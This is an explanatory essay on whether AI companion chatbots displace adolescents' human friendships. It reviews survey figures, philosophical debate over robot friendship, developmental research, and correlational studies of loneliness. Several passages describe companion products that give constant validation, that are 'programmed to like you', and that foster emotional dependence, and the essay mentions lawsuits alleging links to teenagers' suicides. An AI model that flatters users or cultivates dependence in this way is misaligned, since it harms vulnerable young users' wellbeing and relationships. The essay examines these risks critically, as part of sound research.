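# AI companions as substitutes for human friendship in adolescence: the risks and the design responses

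## What is an AI companion, and how do adolescents use one?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company. Some firms build products for this purpose, including Character.AI and Replika. People also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in much the same way, to talk about their day or a quarrel they've had. In both cases the user wants the conversation itself and keeps coming back to it, which distinguishes a companion from a homework helper.

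Programs that hold a conversation have existed for about sixty years, but open-ended conversation became possible only with large language models, and it soon reached teenagers. Snapchat, a messaging app that adolescents use mostly with close friends, added a chatbot called My AI in February 2023 and opened it to all users that April. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) reports that 72% of online UK adolescents had tried My AI by June 2023.

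Adolescents get special attention because they are still learning how to have friends. A chatbot that is available at any hour and seldom disagrees might take up some of the time a teenager would otherwise spend with other people, or meet some of their need for company. A more hopeful view is that a chatbot could give a shy or isolated teenager some comfort, or a safe place to practise social skills.

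### Companion apps and general chatbots

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a presentation for parents by Common Sense Media, describes what three of the dedicated apps offer. On Character.AI, users create characters or talk to existing ones, including celebrities and figures from anime and novels. Replika's makers market it as a personal friend or partner whose looks and personality the user can adjust. Nomi gives each user several companions with their own backstories, who can all join one group chat. Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, rates all three apps unacceptable for under-18s. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides.

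My AI is harder to classify. Vanhoffelen and colleagues call it "social AI", their term for systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs, but it runs on OpenAI's models, as ChatGPT does, and is part of an app that teenagers open for other reasons.

Most teenagers who use chatbots use general-purpose ones. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported on a Pew Research Center poll of 1,458 US teenagers, conducted in September and October 2025. ChatGPT was the most used, followed by Gemini and Meta AI, and The Star's *Survey* (2025) described users of chatbots such as Character.AI as "a much smaller group". In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 which AI they used most. Forty percent named ChatGPT, and no companion app appears among the answers in its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). A study or rule that covers only dedicated companion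 apps would therefore miss much of what teenagers do with chatbots.

### How a program comes to seem like a continuing friend

All these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to provide the continuity. Typically, each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model a text that begins with a persona, a written description of a character's name, temperament and way of speaking. The text also includes notes saved from earlier chats and the latest messages, and the model's reply continues from there. Suppose a girl mentions on Monday that she is dreading Thursday's chemistry test. The software saves a line about it. On Thursday evening that line is part of the text, and the model produces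 a question about how the test went, in the same teasing tone as on Monday. Nothing was thinking about her between the two chats, but the question is what a friend with a good memory would have asked. Common Sense Media notes in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that Nomi's long-term memory creates the illusion of a relationship that deepens over time. General chatbots can now store memories and take on personas too, so these features no longer clearly distinguish companions from them.

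### Loneliness, anthropomorphism and emotional dependence

Loneliness is the feeling of a gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Hours spent in company are a poor measure of it, because a teenager can be lonely despite having a full group chat and may not be lonely when spending a weekend alone with a book.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. A user can know that a companion is software and still feel that it cares. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers in three countries for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. About three-quarters of US and French respondents called a chatbot they often used "nonjudgmental", and many called theirs "warm". These tick-box answers don't show whether the teenagers were describing only the tone of the replies or an attitude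 they believed was behind them.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for comfort to the point where stopping is hard or other parts of life suffer. Few surveys measure it well. In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media counted three signs of "AI dependency": finding it hard to give up AI for a month, finding homework difficult without it, and sometimes feeling that AI understands you better than most people do. Of the children who used AI, 29% showed at least one sign. But the first sign covers AI of every kind, including search summaries, and the second is about schoolwork. Only the third concerns emotion. 11% agreed with it, and a child can feel understood by a chatbot without finding it hard to stop. The 29% therefore measures reliance on AI in general, not the rate of emotional dependence.

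### How many young people use them

The newest figures come from a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives it as 15,925. Among respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion, 82% had looked up information with it, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

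Those two groups must overlap heavily. At most 7% of the sample lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if every one of them used AI as a companion, that would leave 26 of the 33 percentage points, or nearly four in five companion users, who did have such a friendship. So companions do not mainly serve the friendless. The figures are silent on a subtler kind of replacement, in which a teenager keeps her friends but brings less to them. Gallup's researchers were careful here too. Respondents with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and the researchers said this did not establish whether AI adds to human relationships or stands in for them. (Companion users also reported more loneliness, with the same doubt about cause.)

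Users' ratings of their companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was middling. The researchers advised against comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, since young people may expect different things of a chatbot. The sample also mixes school pupils with people in their early twenties, which limits what it can show about adolescents.

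NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered two surveys of younger Americans published in October 2026. In the first, Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, and that nearly three-quarters had done so by 13, the minimum age on most popular chatbots. These figures count any use, so they show only how many children have had the opportunity to treat a chatbot as a friend. The organisation's own survey of 1,204 children in March of the same year found a higher rate of chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds, at 58%. The gap of around ten points is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single percentage.

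The other survey came from the Jed Foundation (JED), a youth suicide prevention charity, which questioned more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR reported that 90% of them had used an AI chatbot. The Jed Foundation (2026) gives a lower figure, four in five, for AI of any type, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), an essay that draws on the full October report, gives 81%. The students all came from 21 schools and districts that take part in JED's programmes. Schools that sign up with a mental health charity may not be typical, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

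There is less evidence from outside the United States. In September 2026 the youth organisation Young Life released a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of respondents said they had one. That share is close to Gallup's result.

Bickham and colleagues at the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 at the end of 2025 and published the results in May 2026. In the United States 30% said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialise, compared with 34% in Brazil and 13% in France. Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part, so these percentages are higher than they would be among all teenagers. Roughly three-quarters of US teenagers in Common Sense Media's March survey had used one, which would make the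 American 30% about 22% of all US teenagers. In the same survey, contrary to a common expectation, 46% of US boys saw chatbots as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls, and 40% of boys often used them for role-play, compared with 23% of girls.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the Common Sense Media survey usually used as a baseline for adolescents' use of AI companions. The survey ran in April and May 2025 with a nationally representative sample of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 13% of whom used AI companions every day. Users could pick up to three reasons for using them. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%), and only 6% said that a companion helped them feel less lonely. Six percent of users said they spent more time with companions than with friends. The survey predates Character.AI's restrictions on minors,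 and the market has changed since then.

### What the headline figures count

Robb and Mann found that 72% of US teenagers have used an AI companion, while JED found that 12% of students use AI for friendship or companionship. The gap comes from differences in the questions rather than a drop in use between the two surveys. Across both surveys, the share falls steadily as the wording narrows.

| What the question counted | Share | Survey |
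|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, including ChatGPT in that role | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | 57% | JED, in Nonalgorithmic |
| Use AI companions at least a few times a month | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Use them for any social or relationship purpose | 33% | Robb and Mann |
| Use AI for friendship or companionship | 12% | JED, in Nonalgorithmic |
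| Use or view an AI companion as a friend or best friend | 9% | Robb and Mann |

The definition Robb and Mann gave respondents explains much of the 72%. It described companions as "digital friends or characters", such as Character.AI and Replika, and said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but it excluded homework helpers. Even so, Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi suspects some teenagers counted any chatbot, slightly inflating the numbers. Another result gives her some support, since 46% of the teenagers said they used or saw their companions "as a tool or program", which does not fit the description of a digital friend well.

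The bottom rows of the table are more informative than the top ones about whether chatbots replace friends. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey offers a rough check. In that survey, 13% of children who used AI, or about 11% of all the children surveyed, discussed feelings or personal problems with it at least once a week. When asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% of the whole sample chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so the agreement may be partly luck, but a reasonable reading is that around a third of young people have tried AI for company and about a tenth treat it as something like a friend or confidant. Bickham and colleagues' figures for frequent socialising are higher than that, which may be partly because "often" means different things to different teenagers.

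Wording can also lower a figure. According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, one research team developed its questions with young people, many of whom rejected the idea of synthetic relationships and attached a stigma to the term "AI companion", so the team asked about "AI characters" instead. Some teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night may well answer "no" when a survey asks whether they have a companion.

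Two other often-cited figures, 42% for AI companionship among students and 19% for AI romance, come from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. They may include students who only know someone who uses AI this way. If so, they are higher than the share of students who do it themselves and are not comparable with the figures above.

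## Why might a simulated friend cost a teenager real friendships?

The worry about companions is that human friendship contains something a chatbot can't provide, and that talking to a chatbot makes a teenager less likely to get it from people. The case against companions needs both claims, because novels can't be friends either, yet few parents fear that reading will leave a child friendless.

### Can a chatbot be a friend?

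Philosophers who take up this question usually start with Aristotle. In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, because a person who hopes the wine will keep only wants to drink it later. We wish a friend well for the friend's own sake. Aristotle adds that friends must both wish each other well, and each must know that the other does. He thought people become friends because they are useful to each other, enjoy each other's company, or are good people who value each other's character. Philosophers call this last kind "virtue friendship" and treat it as an ideal that most ordinary friendships don't reach.

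A chatbot plainly can't return a user's goodwill. It can produce the words "I missed you" without having missed anyone. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) accept this in *With Friends Like These* and argue that the user can't be a friend to the chatbot either, an obstacle that other philosophers have mostly overlooked. To care about a friend for her own sake, you have to see her as having a good of her own, meaning that her life can go well or badly whatever anyone else wants from her. They compare a camel with a car. Cyanide is bad for a camel and sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, but a car is in good condition only relative to what people want cars for. A camel eats, drinks and breathes to stay alive, whether or not anyone wants to ride it. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in this respect. A user can grow fond of a chatbot and be upset when it stops working, but it makes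 no sense to want things to go well for the chatbot for its own sake.

Lott and Hasselberger argue that a companion's character is designed to serve customers, even though a user might say she loves the character and has no feelings about the software. They imagine a product called Lamentbot, which portrays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the product would be broken, because misery is part of its specification, just as good cheer is part of an ordinary companion's. They also discuss users' reactions in early 2023, when the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. Users were distraught, and one compared it to losing a best friend. Yet most of the complaints were about what the users had lost, and only a few suggested that the chatbots were suffering.

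The argument applies to existing systems, and anyone who thinks those systems already have interests of their own will reject it. Its most useful point for teenagers is that a human friend could have picked someone else and may still do so. Users of companions often see it as an advantage that the software requires no sacrifice and can't reject them. Lott and Hasselberger see this as a drawback, because close friendships require patience, honesty and forgiveness, and people get better at these by practicing them. An app that is warm to every customer also gives a 15-year-old no evidence about whether other people like her, whereas an invitation to sit with someone at lunch does.

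Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, take a more sympathetic view of what teenagers get from these conversations. Drawing on the psychologist Erik Erikson's view that the main task of adolescence is to form an identity, they argue that teenagers have an intense need to feel seen and understood. An AI's replies can meet that need without the judgement or expectations that come with a parent's. Fu and Zhao call the resulting bond psychologically real but ethically asymmetric. They acknowledge that their theory is untested, but it helps to explain why a teenager who knows her companion is software might still prefer it on a bad evening.

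### Danaher's defence of robot friendship

In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot could be a friend if it behaved like one. He lists four conditions that philosophers commonly set for virtue friendship: the friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, meet as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say that a robot fails all four, chiefly because it has no inner life. Danaher replies that we have no access to a human friend's inner life either. We infer that a friend cares about us from what the friend says and does, so we should infer the same about a robot that behaved equally well. He conceded that the robots of the time didn't behave well enough. Language models have since come much closer, at least in conversation, which makes his argument more pressing.

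Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, argues that people become friends by dropping the act. Defenders of robot friendship treat friendship as a performance, an idea they borrow from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social behaviour to acting. On this view, friends perform when they tell white lies or feign interest, as a waiter does when he smiles at a customer he dislikes. Coggins cites research on people who hide a stigmatised identity. A gay man who lets most people assume he is straight, for example, will tell a friend the truth. Friends disclose things that really happened to them, and a robot has no such experiences to disclose. A companion app can supply a backstory, as Nomi does, and bring up a painful episode from it at the right moment, but nobody lived through that episode. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from the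 Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, also replies that friendly behaviour with no attachment behind it doesn't count as reciprocating care.

The critics have the stronger argument. Danaher is right that we have to judge our friends by their behaviour, but behaviour is evidence of caring, and people treat the two as different whenever they discover that a friend was pretending. The friendship was false, even though the friend really did the favours and said the kind words. With a chatbot, we also have evidence beyond its behaviour, because we know roughly how the software produces its replies.

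Danaher's second defence, which he considers more important, is harder to dismiss. Friendships of usefulness or pleasure are worth having, and they needn't be mutual. If a tennis partner lies about his job, the tennis is still fun. A teenager could enjoy an AI companion in the same way. Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, adds that robots can complement and enhance friendships between people. His example is someone who depends on a friend for care. If a robot takes over some of the caring, the two people can meet more nearly as equals. Similarly, if a boy who rings the same friend every night about his parents' divorce took some of that to a chatbot, the two of them might have room to talk about something else.

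Danaher himself says that all this requires the user to keep the two kinds of relationship distinct. Elder (2016), writing about robots for elderly patients, warned against manufacturing "false friends" and preferred designs that are unlikely to fool anyone, such as Paro, a robot seal. Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis, distinguishes deluded users, who believe that a robot is their friend, from users who knowingly play at friendship as make-believe.

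Make-believe is a normal part of how children learn about friendship, and Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) use this to give a qualified defence of child-robot friendship in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*. They agree that robots can't be virtue friends, but argue that a robot could give a child practice in affection and moral reasoning, much as an imaginary companion or a favourite doll might. One of their conditions is that designers must not present the robot as equivalent to a human companion, for instance by making it return affection as a true friend would. Commercial companions break this condition. *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill's paper on boys and young men, lists typical lines from such products, including asking how the user's day went and promising that he is no longer alone. A 15-year-old is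 also further from the age of imaginary friends than the children Constantinescu and colleagues had in mind.

### What adolescents learn from falling out

A good part of what teenagers learn about friendship comes from things going wrong.

The psychologist Thao Ha of Arizona State University has studied teenage couples for twenty years, partly by filming them as they discuss subjects such as jealousy. She described the recordings in *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a March 2026 panel discussion from the Center for the Developing Adolescent. Some couples dismiss the subject and others go straight to accusations. A few, more mature in Ha's view, say that they do get jealous sometimes and then talk about it. When one partner tells the other to stop messaging someone, the other may give in or protest, and the first then has to deal with that reaction. Ha believes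 that teenagers build up a "menu" of responses from many small exchanges like these and carry it through life. In her data, how they learned to resolve conflict, set boundaries and negotiate intimacy mattered a great deal to the quality of their later relationships. A continuing failure to resolve conflicts predicted depression, loneliness and anxiety.

When a girl finds out that her friend has passed on a secret, she has to decide whether to bring it up, listen to an explanation she only half believes, say that she was hurt, and wait to see what the friend does. If they make up, she has learned that a friendship can survive an argument, and she will be less frightened of the next one. The friend has learned what happens when you pass on a secret. A teenager can't learn either lesson from an AI companion, because it has no other friends to gossip with and no feelings to hurt.

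Constantinescu and colleagues discuss a more general version of this point by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who fears that robot companions could cause "moral deskilling". In her view, people acquire moral skills by practising them where they have good examples to copy and can learn from feedback when they fail. Patience is one such skill. Other children make a child wait, but a robot gives her what she wants at once, so she has no reason to become patient with it.

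Social failure also starts to hurt more in adolescence. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist on the same panel as Ha, explained that as the brain matures, teenagers become able to think about abstractions such as their own reputation, and therefore to brood about them. Depression and social anxiety become much more common at around the same time. So teenagers face these disputes at an age when losing a friend feels like a judgment on them, which makes software that can't think less of them especially attractive.

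Ha's findings have limits as evidence against companions. Her recordings show couples, so applying them to friendship takes a modest extra step. Her long-term findings could also have other explanations, since an even temper or a stable home could make a person good at arguments at 15 and good at relationships at 25. The conflicts that couples failed to resolve went with worse outcomes, so the value lies in repairing a conflict rather than just having one, and a teenager whose classmates torment her gets little chance to do that. Finally, the findings don't establish how much practice is enough. A girl who spends all day at school gets a good deal of it whether or not she talks to a chatbot at night.

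Some teenagers were missing this practice before chatbots. Alison Lee, who researches human connection and AI, told the panel about a case that didn't involve AI. A high school student didn't know how to approach a friend after an argument. The group chat went silent because the others had started a new one without her. Then she saw a photo of them all together with the caption "real ones only". An AI companion might have made it easier for her to leave things as they were, or it might have helped her write the first message.

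### The Arizona State University paper

Ha applied her account of learning to chatbots in a June 2026 paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. EducationHQ gives its title as *How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health*. Two of her four co-authors, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, were high school students from the project's youth advisory board.

*AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, the university's summary of the paper in ASU News, describes two risks. The first is "relational displacement," in which adolescents talk to AI instead of people. Losing difficult conversations is a particular concern, because they build skills that help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness. The second is "maladaptive relational learning," which means forming unrealistic expectations. A teenager used to instant replies and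 constant validation may come to expect them from friends and partners. According to the paper, this could over time leave a young person more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) labels the paper a peer-reviewed commentary that draws on survey data and the youth advisory board. That is weaker support than "study shows" in ASU's headline suggests, and the paper is best read as a well-informed hypothesis. The surveys show only that many teenagers use AI, and they include the Center for Democracy and Technology's figures for friendship and romance, which may overstate teenagers' own use. The young advisers were well placed to describe what they and their peers do, such as asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, but a handful of students can't show how common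 the habit is or what happens to people who have it. The strongest support is Ha's earlier work on how couples learn from each other, which did not involve chatbots.

Ha and her co-authors also accept that AI can help teenagers who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or have little access to counselling. They think a well-designed system could prompt a teenager to reflect and then steer her towards people.

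### Four ways the loss could come about

**Hours taken from friends.** Time spent with a chatbot replaces time spent on something else. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* treats companions partly as applications that take up time and psychological resources. The effect on friendships depends on which activity the chatbot replaces. A chat at one in the morning probably replaces sleep or scrolling, while a chat during the lunch break may replace time with a friend. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, one in five US teenagers who use companions spent at least as much time with them as with their human friends, though Gill cites the figure as if it covered all US teenagers. The ratio is weak evidence of displacement, because a teenager who hardly sees her friends can spend as much time with a companion as with them while using it very little.

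ASU's youth advisers pointed out that students now ask AI for help with homework when they might have messaged a classmate. Plenty of friendships start with a request like that, so even a homework tool that doesn't seem like a friend could reduce a teenager's human contact.

Loneliness is unpleasant, which is part of why people contact their friends. If a companion eases the loneliness, the user may feel less need to contact anyone, although her friendships haven't changed. Constantinescu and colleagues report the related worry that children who grow up with easy artificial company will have less reason to pursue human company, which is harder. *Fatal deception*, a paper on generative AI and vulnerable users, uses the term "parasocial preference" for replacing human ties with frictionless digital ones. One of the lawsuits it describes was about a 32-year-old woman, and cases like hers can't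 show how teenagers generally respond.

Relief could also help friendships. After a humiliating day at school, a boy who has calmed down with a chatbot's help may be better company the next morning than one who has lain awake. Reasoning alone won't settle whether relief does more good or harm. But if relief can weaken friendships, a companion that is very good at easing loneliness tonight could be bad for them over a year. An experiment that finds less loneliness after a single chat is therefore not evidence against this harm.

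**Avoidance of hard conversations.** Young people told Lee's team in December 2024 that they turned to AI because it didn't judge them and they could get advice without worrying about repercussions. A boy who has quarrelled with his girlfriend might turn to a chatbot, which has only his account and assures him that his feelings are valid. He feels better, but the quarrel is unresolved. Another boy might ask how to apologise and then do it. According to Gill, companions may make it normal for boys to avoid conflict, but may also let them practise an apology with little risk. The difference is whether the boy goes on to talk to the other person.

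Even when a teenager keeps a friendship, they may contribute less to it. One of Lee's youth fellows told her that his peers pass their texts, direct messages and emails through AI, which he called a "mask machine". These teenagers still spend time on their friends, so counting hours or messages in a survey would not reveal a problem. But the software may be finding the tactful wording for them, which is the skill they need to practise.

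A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that young people who use platforms such as Character.AI in place of friends develop a model of friendship based on what a machine can provide. Ortega similarly told ASU News that such software is "programmed to like you" and that if everything satisfies you, you learn nothing from obstacles. In his essay, Danaher anticipated the objection that people who get used to undemanding pleasure from robots might look for the same from their human friends, which he called the "corrosion problem." He thought the fear was overstated and suggested that treating robots as if they were human could even train people's empathy.

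Expectations spread in this way only if a teenager applies to people what she has learned from software, and people are often good at keeping such things separate. Dog owners, for example, don't expect their friends to be as obedient as their dogs. Constantinescu and colleagues cite research in which children regarded robots as neither alive nor not alive, so children may have different expectations of robots from the start. AI companions are harder to keep separate because they use the same medium as friends do. On Snapchat, My AI answers within seconds in the app where a teenager may be waiting four hours for a friend to reply. That makes the comparison easy to draw, but it doesn't show that the comparison makes teenagers less patient with their friends. Of the four routes, this one depends most on an untested assumption.

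### Displacement, compensation and stimulation

All four routes are forms of displacement, meaning that companion use reduces the time or effort a person puts into human relationships, or their desire for them. Researchers considered the same idea when young people first went online, and they developed two rival hypotheses. One is the compensation hypothesis, that people who already have poor relationships go online to make up for them. The other is the stimulation hypothesis, that online contact strengthens existing friendships.

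The compensation explanation also applies readily to chatbots. Gill cites a UK survey by Internet Matters in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used AI chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. A quarter of the vulnerable children would also rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12% of the others. The first result fits compensation well, since the children themselves gave a lack of company as their reason for using chatbots. The preference for AI is more ambiguous, because it could be a cause of heavy use or a result of it.

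Lee's research suggests that young people whose relationships are poor may still have many of them. Her team asked young people how many friends and supportive adults they had, and whether they could "be real" with them and ask them for help without feeling like a burden. The best predictor of showing signs of addiction to AI and turning to it before people was being unable to open up to others, regardless of how many friends and supportive adults they had. Lee had expected it to be isolation. Her finding would explain how companions can appeal to young people even though Gallup found that nearly all of them have a strong friendship. Lee told the panel that this inability "led to" attachment to AI and displacement of people, but survey answers can't establish which came first. Young people who have spent months confiding in software that never reacts with discomfort may find people harder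 to confide in. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a call for longitudinal research on the similar question of whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or whether using it contributes to their later difficulties.

Stimulation fits AI companions less well. A teenager who sent instant messages in 2005 was mostly writing to people she knew from school, so the messages were contact with her friends. Fu and Zhao observe that virtual interaction before generative AI always had a human at each end. A chat with a companion can strengthen a friendship only indirectly, through advice, confidence or practice. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists better relationships with other people among the possible benefits. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a review on early childhood, Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) expect AI to support development when sessions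 are short, have a goal and lead towards human contact, an adult helps to direct them, and the system behaves predictably. They expect open-ended, unsupervised companionship to substitute for human contact. They rely partly on studies of older children and of autism therapy, so their expectations are an informed guess even for children under five.

The three hypotheses predict different things:

| | Displacement | Compensation | Stimulation |
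|---|---|---|---|
| State of friendships before use begins | Good or poor | Already poor | Good or poor, but the user needs people to go back to |
| Friendships after use increases | Less contact, effort or closeness than before | No further decline because of the use | More contact or closeness |
| Friendships if researchers get some teenagers to stop | They recover, at least partly | Little change, though the teenagers may feel worse | They lose some of the benefit |

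A single survey can't distinguish displacement from compensation, because both hypotheses predict that heavy users will be lonelier than other teenagers. Surveying the same teenagers several times is better, especially if researchers track how each teenager changes and don't only compare her with her classmates. But an outside event could still affect both friendships and chatbot use. For example, a girl who changes schools might lose her friends and have more time for chatbots in the same month. Random assignment removes that problem, but few experiments last more than a few weeks, and the harm that Ha describes would build up over years of missed practice.

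More than one hypothesis may be true. A boy may start using a companion because he has nobody to talk to, as the compensation hypothesis predicts, and then stop looking for anybody because the companion is good enough. A classmate may get useful advice from her companion and reconcile with her sister. A study that averaged these two results could find no effect, so studies need to report which teenagers gain and which lose. They also need to measure more than the number of friends or the hours spent with them, because neither would change if a girl still saw her friends every day but stopped confiding in them.

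Research on whether AI companions cost teenagers real friendships has barely begun. Hopelab reports that a team at the University of North Carolina reviewed the published social science on adolescents and AI and found a field "in its earliest stages". Most of the developmental research was about education, less than 15% of it addressed mental health, and even fewer studies looked at companionship or social development. Brookings also finds little evidence on how children compare their interactions with AI to human relationships. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will collect data from their phones as they use them. The data could show whether teenagers turn to a chatbot before or after problems with a partner, and whether the couple then talk to each other.

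## Are young people who use companions lonelier, and is the use to blame?

Gallup found that respondents aged 15 to 22 who use AI companions report more loneliness. The researchers, whom Gault quotes, left three explanations open. Lonely young people may turn to AI, AI companionship may affect their social lives, or other circumstances may explain both.

Other answers in the survey make the first and third explanations plausible. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, so some young people probably turn to chatbots for the same reason. Loneliness was also more common among respondents who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often talked with family or friends they knew in person. Since young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use companions, some of the loneliness among companion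 users may have little to do with AI.

### How selection creates a correlation

In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, 20 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use companions, and so do a fifth of the other 80. Using a companion has no effect on loneliness in this example.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 10 | 16 | 26 | 38% |
| Don't use one | 10 | 64 | 74 | 14% |

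A survey of these teenagers would find that users were nearly three times as likely to be lonely. The whole difference comes from who chose to use a companion, which statisticians call selection.

Users can be lonelier than non-users even if companions reduce loneliness. Suppose 10 of 26 users were lonely before they started, and companions relieved the loneliness of 3 and made no one lonelier. Then 7 of the 26, or 27%, would still be lonely, twice the rate among non-users. A single survey could show much the same gap if companions were making some users lonelier.

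Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing users with non-users who resemble them in age, sex, number of friends and so on. That works only for characteristics the survey asked about.

### Which Character.AI users fared worst

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging, so loneliness is only one part of the results. They also analysed nearly 465,000 messages from chat histories that 237 participants donated.

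Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore measured companionship in three ways, using participants' main reason for use, their descriptions of the relationship, and the share of their donated chats that involved companionship. On all three measures, companionship was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively. The associations were small to moderate (coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27). The two survey-based models, which also included age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use, explained only about 14% of the variation in well-being.

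Intensive use in itself was associated with *higher* well-being (0.27), but the intensity scale partly measured how proud people were of using chatbots, and people who are proud of a hobby may well be happier. The link disappeared when the researchers measured companionship from the chat histories.

Users fared worst if they came mainly for companionship and either used the chatbots intensively or told them a great deal about themselves. These two findings are shakier than the main one. They appeared when the researchers grouped people by their stated main reason for using the chatbots, which only about 130 people said was companionship, but not when they grouped people by how they described the relationship. Selection also seems most likely in the self-disclosure finding. Among the conversations in which users revealed most, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts.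 Many of those users were probably distressed before they started using the app, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may come first.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. But this use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether someone's social network was small or large. The survey therefore shows no sign that companions made up for missing friends, or that they were especially harmful to people with few.

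The university's own account of the study, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. But in the paper, intensive use went with higher well-being overall, and the coefficients imply that this positive link was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average network size) than for people with large ones (about 0.14).

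Not all surveys of other groups find that companion users are worse off. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and the factors that mattered included social network size, problematic use, and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, companion users were less lonely than others, especially if they had little human contact. But users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly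 among the lonely.

Selection effects can make companions look helpful as well as harmful. A 75-year-old who chats with an AI may be less lonely because she is healthier than her neighbours, or because the grandchild who set it up for her also visits. So the older adults' lower loneliness is no better evidence of benefit than the Character.AI users' lower well-being is of harm.

### Asking users whether AI replaced people

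Researchers can also ask users directly whether chatbots have taken time from their friends. In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Taorong Xiao surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including one that they now spent some of the time they used to spend with friends or family chatting with AI. The average answer was close to the middle of the five-point scale. Heavier users agreed more (a correlation of 0.44), and people who agreed more were lonelier (0.36). After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, each extra point on a five-point scale of companion use was associated with about a quarter of a point more on a four-point loneliness scale. The reported loss of time with people statistically accounted for a third of that association.

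However, the link between heavy use and social withdrawal is built into the wording of the statements. One asked people whether they made fewer plans to see others in person because they chatted with AI so often. Only someone who chats often can fully agree, so agreement will correlate with heavy use whatever has happened to the person's social life. A lonely user may also blame the chatbot for friendships that had faded anyway. Xiao acknowledges the overlap in wording and treats the answers as perceptions.

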